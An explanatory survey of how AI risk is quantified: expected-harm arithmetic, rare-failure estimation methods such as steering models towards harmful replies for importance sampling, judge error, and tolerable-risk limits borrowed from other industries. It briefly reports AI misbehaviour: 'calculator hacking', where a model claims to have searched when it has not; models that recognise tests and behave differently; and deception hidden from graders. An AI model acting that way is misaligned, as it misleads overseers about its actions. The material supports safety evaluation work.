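Expected harm is therefore most informative for someone who bears a very large number of similar risks, such as an insurer or a government. It is less informative for the person who loses $1 million. (Whether a million people losing $1 each is morally as bad as one person losing $1 million is a separate question, which the arithmetic can't answer.)

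### A worked example: AI and cybercrime

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to cyberattacks. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks on whole countries, and for each one they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline, the harm without AI, of about $500 billion a year. This estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and also used worldwide spending on cybersecurity. It is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to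 the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

One of the ten pathways is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. The baseline has 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The researchers then add an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume that it leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

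5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten tries. The 10% and the unchanged success rate for the original 50,000 attempts are assumptions. If the original attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, this pathway would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Across all ten pathways, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure scalar, which represents how much of the danger remains under each condition and is 1 for public access.

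| Release condition | Exposure scalar | Added harm per year if the baseline is $500 billion | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
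| Access for vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The scalar for vetted customers varies by attacker because some are harder to keep out. A petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

The same calculation can start with a limit on harm and show how much safeguards must reduce exposure to meet it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California law, exposure would have to fall to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. It would have to fall to about 7.4% if the baseline were $100 billion, and to about 0.74% if it were $1 trillion. A company could use such a percentage as a target and have outsiders test whether its identity checks, monitoring and refusals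 achieve it.

Anterola and colleagues chose the parameters themselves to illustrate the method, and they warn against using them to decide whether to release a model. They cite no source for the scalars. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence of where the harm comes from. For ransomware against large companies, they also estimate the success probability by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they used, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

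The model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The researchers make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm stays above $1 billion for every baseline in the range. Even with the lowest baseline, that conclusion would fail only if the estimate of added harm were about 14 times too high.

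But the total depends little on what the AI model can do. Most of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, which the network test does not measure. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year. The calculation therefore shows the effect of release conditions better than it distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

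Each figure in the calculation is also a single best guess, although some inputs could be several times too high or too low. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), recommends using Bayesian networks to deal with this uncertainty. An analyst draws the factors that lead to harm as linked points and gives each one probabilities that depend on the factors before it. For phishing, these factors could include how convincing the AI's messages are, how many the attackers send and how well the victims' filters work. New evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the others. The result is a range of possible outcomes instead of one number.

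### Why there is no figure for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't produce a number. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check their estimates against data and correct them. Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. N is therefore close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can still estimate all three, but they have no record of real attacks to check the estimates against.

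The researchers break P into six stages, from planning an attack to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. P may therefore stay low even if an attacker gets a lot of help with one stage. In an invented chain of three stages with success probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10%, the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. A chatbot that made the 50% stage certain would only double this to 0.2%, because the other two stages would be as hard as before.

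That reassurance is weaker if an attacker has more than one route through a stage. If there are two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The researchers think that some stages have alternative routes, and that AI tools for design and laboratory work are beginning to weaken barriers that used to depend on practical skill.

Existing tests don't establish how much AI helps an attacker. Some measure knowledge that leading models have already mastered, while others cover only part of an attack. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process. Participants helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the reported ratios had no confidence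 intervals, so these differences could be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the field first needs careful expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. A developer declaring the problem solved therefore can't yet support a claim such as "expected deaths are below one a year" with much more than opinion.

### Putting severity on one scale

Adding up different failures requires a common unit of severity, though no unit captures every aspect of severity. Koessler and colleagues see a practical advantage in a common unit, because a company that uses one to measure both cyber and biological risks can set equally strict limits for both.

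Deaths are relatively easy to count and to compare across industries. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counted only deaths when it compared natural and man-made hazards in 1981. This measure leaves out injuries, financial losses and damage to rights, so a fraud that ruins thousands of people counts as harmless. It also gives the death of a child the same weight as the death of someone in their last week of life.

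*Years of healthy life* correct for this by counting how much life a person loses. The NRC comparison included a simple version, the shortening of an average lifespan. Health economists also count years lived with illness or disability, multiplied by a weight. If a condition has a weight of 0.2, living with it for ten years counts as losing two healthy years. Somebody has to choose the weight, and people with the condition may disagree with it. The unit also favours the young, since preventing a death at 30 saves more years than preventing one at 80, and it doesn't count losses of money or liberty.

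Dollars can cover the widest range of harms, including deaths. Governments often put a dollar value on deaths based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The result depends on whom researchers ask, since poor people can afford to pay less. A dollar total also doesn't show who bears the loss, and a $1,000 loss that is minor for one household can be a month's rent for another. Anterola and colleagues measured the harm from biological attacks in casualties partly to avoid the disputed conversion of deaths into dollars.

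Violations of rights are hard to measure on this scale. When the European Commission assessed the planned AI Act, it said it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Judges do sometimes put a price on a violation. Gasiola and colleagues describe a case in which an EU court awarded one person €400 after the Commission unlawfully transferred their personal data to another country.

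Sorting harms into *ordered classes*, such as minor, serious and catastrophic, avoids having to put a price on them. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Gasiola and colleagues favour this approach for rights, because courts already rank rights when they decide which of two should prevail in a case.

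Classes are easy to misuse in calculations, however. Some analysts number them and multiply the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a harm with severity 5 and likelihood 1 then gets the same score as one with severity 1 and likelihood 5. If a "catastrophic" harm is 10,000 times worse than a "minor" one, scoring it as only five times worse understates the difference by a factor of 2,000. Classes also can't be added, because nobody has said how many minor harms equal a serious one.

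An analyst can avoid some of these problems by reporting deaths, dollars and rights violations separately. This leaves no single total to compare with a limit, so the decision-maker has to weigh the harms against each other openly.

### Keeping scenario, likelihood and consequence apart

Many risk analysts think that multiplying probability by severity discards too much information. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) instead define risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They object to "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent small loss when the two products are the same. Their definition lists the two as separate entries.

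A table of triplets can be turned into a curve that shows the probability of at least a given amount of harm. Over a billion interactions, the probability of losing $2 million or more is practically zero for A and 26% for B. Regulators in other industries often draw such curves for deaths, plotting the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators seem to set limits using several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than they limit a single expected value, at least for deaths.

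The dispute is also about whose view of risk counts. In Probe International's essay *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), an engineer recalls learning that probability and consequence are interchangeable, and that anyone who disagrees is irrational and uneducated. He came to regard this as a prejudice of his profession.

The product is useful because decisions often require a single number. A company with a fixed safety budget has to choose between reducing A and reducing B, and it can't work out how to divide the money from a list of triplets alone. The two approaches are compatible, since anyone with the list can calculate the product. But nobody can recover the list from the product, so a developer who claims that a risk is low enough should publish both.

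### The blind spot for improbable extreme harms

Ranking failures by expected harm can put an extreme harm below a trivial one. Suppose a third failure, C, costs $100 million and happens once in a trillion interactions. Its expected harm is $0.0001 per interaction, a tenth of A's. A regulator who ignored everything below $0.0005 would act on A and B but not C. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they think it conflicts with how the AI Act treats the worst harms.

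They describe an alternative called the severity-first approach. A regulator first asks how severe the harm could be, and estimates its probability only if the severity is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of $100,000, the regulator would examine B and C but not A. A probability-first approach starts with likelihood instead. With a cut-off of once in a million interactions, the regulator would examine only A. The order matters because the first test removes some cases before anyone considers the other factor.

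Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as implicitly putting severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The ban is based on what the practice does to people's rights, without any estimate of how often it would harm them. A system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas can later move to a lower class if its probability of harm is low.

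Considering severity first removes the blind spot only if severe harms then face a stricter rule. If the regulator examined C but applied the same limit of $0.0005, C would still pass. The regulator could instead set a lower limit for such harms, or treat C as unacceptable until the developer shows that it is improbable enough.

Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set limits that are too strict if they consider only whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely that harm is, because other obstacles can prevent it. Someone can describe a path to disaster for almost any general-purpose technology. Putting severity first can also mean overlooking failures like A, which do trivial harm in each case but may do a lot in total.

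A defender of expected harm could answer that the blind spot comes from measuring severity badly. If people consider one loss of $100 million worse than 100 million losses of $1, the severity figure can include that judgement. For example, raising each cost to the power of 1.2 gives A a score of 0.001, B about 0.016 and C about 0.004, so C now ranks above A. This keeps the formula, but the scores are no longer in dollars, and the choice of 1.2 largely decides the ranking. People would then disagree about the exponent instead of the formula, and fewer people may notice that disagreement.

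### Harms whose average is unstable

In the A and B example, every occurrence of a failure does the same harm. In reality severity varies, and for some kinds of harm a few enormous cases dominate the average. Statisticians call such harms heavy-tailed, and deaths in wars and pandemics are examples. Touzet and colleagues mention heavy tails as one reason to keep revising models of AI risk.

A simple heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is $1, the probability that a loss exceeds x dollars is:

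P(loss > x) = 1 / x^α

The number α controls how quickly large losses become rare. When α is greater than 1, the average loss is α / (α − 1) dollars. With α = 1.2 the average is $6, and with α = 1.05 it is $21, although the two distributions look nearly the same for ordinary losses. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the product of frequency and severity has no finite value.

Even a finite average can be hard to estimate. With α = 1.1, the average loss is $11, and half of all losses are below $2. About a quarter of that average comes from losses above $1 million, which happen about once in four million failures. A developer who recorded 100,000 failures would probably see none of these losses and would usually calculate an average well below $11.

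Real harms have an upper limit, because a company can't lose more money than exists and a disease can't kill more people than are alive. The average harm is therefore finite, but the assumed limit can determine its value. With α = 0.5, capping losses at $1 million gives an average of about $2,000, while capping them at $1 trillion gives about $2 million.

It is better not to rely on the average alone. A developer could report the probability of losses above $1 million, $1 billion and so on, as Kaplan and Garrick's approach allows. These probabilities are finite whatever the value of α, though those for the largest losses are still hard to estimate. The developer could also limit the largest possible loss directly, for example by capping how much money an AI agent can transfer. Such a limit doesn't require knowing α, and it makes the average much more stable.

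### Harms that cannot be undone

Expected harm is an average over many repetitions, but some failures would rule out any repetition. A company that pays for failure B can recover in later years. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, they would have no later chance to make up for the loss.

Small probabilities accumulate over the years, as they do over repeated attempts to get past a chatbot's refusals. A 0.1% chance of harm each year becomes about 9.5% over a century. For a recoverable harm, a regulator may need only the yearly figure. For an irreversible one, the probability over the whole period of use is more relevant, because a single occurrence would do permanent damage.

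Supporters of expected harm can account for permanent loss by including everything that people would lose afterwards in the severity figure. This may be manageable for a lost archive or an extinct species. For the loss of humanity's future, the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives to people who don't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the difficult moral judgements behind any limit on risk. If that weight is large, even a tiny probability can outweigh every other failure in the sum, and an error in estimating it then matters more than the precision of all the other estimates.

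Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all go beyond averages for their worst cases, combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Engineers can give such guarantees when they have designed a system's parts and understand how those parts behave. Developers can rarely do the same for today's AI models, because they produce them by training and don't have a complete account of how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that are provably safe, at least against the most severe harms.

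## Measuring how often a rare failure happens

To calculate expected harm, a developer needs to know how often each failure happens. Developers can measure common failures by counting them, but many serious failures are too rare for that. A failure that happens once in a million interactions will probably not appear in a test of 10,000 questions, even if it happens many times in a year of heavy use.

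### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model answers n test questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the developer rules out any p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

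p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. GPT-5.4-mini with a checklist approved none of 114 prohibited doses, so its true rate on such questions could still be as high as 2.6%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. A developer who then retrains the model to remove the fault has a new model and, strictly speaking, has to start counting again.

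The trials also have to come from the deployment distribution, the mix of requests that the system receives in real use. Asking one easy question three million times would meet the required number of trials but show almost nothing about how often the system fails on other questions.

Even an honest test with no failures supports only a limited prediction. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half. After three million such trials, the chance that the next billion interactions will have no failures is only about 0.3%. A different starting assumption would change these figures, but the confidence would then come partly from that assumption.

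### What software engineers concluded in the 1990s

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The flight-critical parts of an airliner should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. The rule of three implies that showing this would take three billion flights without a failure, which is about 3.4 million years of continuous testing on one machine, or 3,400 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

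NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish such low rates for software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults testers have found so far, also need too much testing. They then considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version failed, another could still work. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, and they fail independently, both fail on the same run only once in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates.

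AI developers make a similar assumption when they put a filter behind a model. If the model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one in 1,000 harmful replies, the combined rate looks like one in a million. But if the requests that make the model fail also tend to make the filter fail, the filter might miss one in ten of those replies, and the true rate would be one in 10,000.

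Other specialists reached similar conclusions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites 1993 work by Littlewood and Strigini on the same limit. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

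Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run a million short conversations in parallel. Researchers can therefore measure a failure rate of one in a million by counting failures, at least when replies are short and there is a good way to recognise failures. For much rarer failures, or for tasks that take an AI agent hours, they need a method other than running more trials.

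### Making the failure more common on purpose

Some of the recent work goes back to Wu and Hilton (2024) at the Alignment Research Center. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models and asked how often random text would make a model predict a particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The token would almost never have appeared in a plain sample of that size.

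The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. The researcher draws inputs from an altered distribution q in which the failure is more common, and then corrects for the alteration. If the original distribution gives an input x the probability p(x), each failure found counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated rate = average over samples from q of [p(x) / q(x) if x is a failure, otherwise 0]

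Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any failures. It uses the activations, a list of numbers that the model computes from the input just before predicting a token. The method splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs produce about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. It then counts how many of these would lead to the rare token. This works well only if the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated, and it was less accurate than importance sampling in their experiments.

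They still think such methods deserve more research, because importance sampling helps little when nobody can find an input that makes the model fail. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

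*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to harmful replies from ordinary chat models. It first showed why one reply per question is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each.

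To estimate these small probabilities with less computation, they made a deliberately unsafe copy of each model. They recorded the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the activations while the model wrote. This made harmful replies much more likely. They then brought the copy closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the copy write only the beginning of a reply. An AI judge marked the harmful replies, and the researchers weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it.

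Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe copy gives it once in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the copy contains about 50 harmful ones, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate of the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would contain no failures 95% of the time.

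In Angell and colleagues' experiments, the estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. If the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original, some of the original's failures will hardly ever appear in the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low.

The comparison with plain sampling used 10,000 replies per request, which is too few to check rates much below one in 10,000. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the method estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would reply harmfully five times in a trillion. Confirming a rate that low by the rule of three would take about 600 billion replies. When another AI reworded the request, without trying to trick the model, the estimate rose to 0.15%. A correct estimate for one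 wording can therefore be far too low for another.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that needs no unsafe copy. It repeatedly rewrites the end of a reply and accepts or rejects each change so that the replies drift towards rare behaviour. The researchers tested it on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and measured how hard the text was to read, not whether it was harmful.

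### Extrapolating from the worst requests

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to look for rare replies to a given request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how a model will respond to the worst requests when it receives far more requests than it did in the test. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour in one reply. A request that produces the behaviour 1% of the time usually looks harmless in a single trial, but its elicitation probability shows how close the model is to failing.

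They turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the score of the worst request among n should follow a straight line:

score of the worst of n requests ≈ c + d × ln n

Jones and colleagues estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in a small test and then extend the line. If the worst of 100 requests produces the failure 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 produces it 1% of the time, the line predicts about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

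The forecasts can also give the chance that at least one reply will be harmful when the model answers each request once. As with repeated attempts to get past a refusal, this chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce a harmful reply.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, versus 34% for the new one. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a risky model look ready for release.

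Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes little compute. A model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude. The extrapolation also holds only if the worst requests in the small test resemble the worst ones in real use. If one request in a million contains a trick that works every time, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary requests may not reveal it.

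### Reaching a rare failure in stages

RARETRAP, a method from September 2026, estimates a small probability by breaking it into several larger ones. It requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power.

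For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. Eshra and colleagues began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. They made small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping a change only if the new reply was still at least that long, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth now had at least 1,719 tokens. After another round the cut-off was 8,118 tokens, and in the final group about a third of the replies reached the target. The estimate is the product of these shares:

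0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The rate is about one prompt in 3,000, and the procedure took 3,700 replies in total. Plain sampling with the same number of replies would have found about one such case, too few for a useful estimate. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached the target for about one prompt in 76.

The method relies on partial failures to identify which prompts are getting closer to the target. Length is a convenient scale, but it is less clear how to measure whether one polite refusal is closer than another to revealing a dangerous recipe.

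The prompts are also unlike ordinary questions. The method produces each one by turning 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Replacing that second model changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100, even though the model under test stayed the same. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. They compared the method with plain sampling in four settings and found that the average estimates agreed, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

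### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has taken nearly the opposite approach, using real requests and accepting that it will miss very rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share it flagged as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

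OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. When the true rate changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour covered by OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

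For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues expected their simulation to beat the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but on average it did only about as well. Many of the rates had barely changed. Among the 11 that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since dealt with what it suspects was the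 main difference, but agents that use outside tools are still hard to simulate.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a failure that nobody has thought of is harder. If a known failure never appeared in about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would bound its rate at about one in 230,000. For unknown kinds of failure, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds, which raised the threshold to about one in 35,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

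### Whose requests the rate describes

All these estimates are proportions, but they are not proportions of the same thing.

| Method | What the estimate is a share of | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-probability estimation (Wu and Hilton) | Random strings of tokens | The model's internal workings |
| Importance sampling with an unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | Replies to one fixed request | The model's internal workings |
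| Forecasts from the worst requests (Jones and colleagues) | Requests that another AI wrote on one topic | Token probabilities, or many replies per request |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Artificial prompts from a second model's vocabulary | Ordinary use |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Recent ChatGPT conversations | Private conversation records |

Only the last method starts from something close to the deployment distribution, and even OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data, so old public conversations can still be useful.

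The mix of requests also changes after release. Suppose a model fails on 1% of one kind of request and never on any other, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 interactions. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If a new feature makes that kind of request ten times as common, the overall rate rises to one in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Estimates from past traffic also don't account for attackers, who change the mix deliberately, or for a model that recognises tests and may behave differently once they are over.

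Knowing where failures occur can save a great deal of testing. In the same example, a developer who tested only the risky kind of request would need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1% on those requests, and therefore below one in a million overall. Uniform sampling would need three million. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions of their method could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. The smaller test is enough only if failures elsewhere are negligible, which 300 trials on one kind of request can't show.

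### When the judge fails more often than the model

Somebody or something also has to decide which replies count as failures. Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers usually give the job to another AI model. Suppose this judge catches every real failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies, and the true failure rate is one in a million. In a million replies there will be:

| | Number of replies | Flagged by the judge |
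|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless replies | 999,999 | About 1,000 |

The measured rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times too high, and only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the true rate rose tenfold, the number of flags would rise only from about 1,001 to 1,010, well within the random variation between tests.

Subtracting the false alarms doesn't help much. Even if the developer knew that the false-positive rate was exactly 0.1%, they would need about four billion replies to clearly distinguish one extra failure per million from noise. But the developer would also have to estimate the false-positive rate, and a small error in that estimate would be larger than the failure rate being measured. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the model's replies.

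A better remedy is to have people check the flagged replies. At five minutes each, the thousand or so flags from a million replies would take about 83 hours, which is manageable for a company. A second AI judge would cost less. If it also flagged 0.1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, both judges would flag only about one harmless reply in a million. Butler and Finelli distrusted this assumption of independence, and it is doubtful for two language models, which may wrongly flag the same replies.

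Some judges have much lower false-positive rates than the one in this example. In real conversations with GPT-5, OpenAI's grader flagged extremist content in only about one reply in a million, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can't have been much higher. But the same grader produced both OpenAI's forecasts and the later measurements, so the close match between them doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it consistently missed half of all failures, both numbers would be too low by the same factor.

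Overlooked failures also weaken the rule of three. If a judge catches 70% of failures, showing a rate below one in a million takes about 4.3 million clean trials instead of three million. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, clean trials provide no evidence about that kind, however many are run. Williams and colleagues note that graders often have to rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. A future model that reasons less openly could therefore have a lower measured rate of deception while deceiving people just as often.

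## Choosing an acceptable level of risk

ISO/IEC's definition of safety doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable, so somebody has to choose a limit. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or measures a risk. That order is sensible because a developer who measures the risk first can set the limit just above the result.

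People have set risk limits by copying those of older industries, restricting large accidents more tightly than small ones, weighing costs against benefits, studying what the public accepts, and comparing a new system with whatever it replaces. These methods can give limits that differ by factors of thousands, partly because they measure different things.

### Limits borrowed from older industries

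The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that each type of failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers derived this number from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. Applying one in a billion to a whole AI system is therefore a hundred times stricter than aviation's limit for all system failures combined.

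The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which its author compiled with help from a language model, lists limits from about ten fields. The table includes some of them, along with the FAA's.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Space launches (US) | Harm to the public as a whole | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| Nuclear power (US) | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Nuclear power (US) | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per year |
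| Nuclear power (France) | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Ordinary buildings (Europe) | Structural failure | About 1 in 800,000 per year |
| Cars | Random hardware fault in the brakes of all wheels | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Airliners | One type of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per hour |

Some of these limits are closer together than they look because they are stated in different units. A limit of one in a billion per hour is about one in 114,000 per year of continuous operation, which is close to the American limit for a large nuclear release.

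The US nuclear regulator also has a goal relative to other dangers. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, and there is a matching goal for cancer. In the 1980s an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000, so the goal allowed a plant to add about 1 in 2 million. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, regulators still refer to figures based on that decade's death rates.

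Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces, uses three bands of risk instead of a single limit. It normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company must adopt every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

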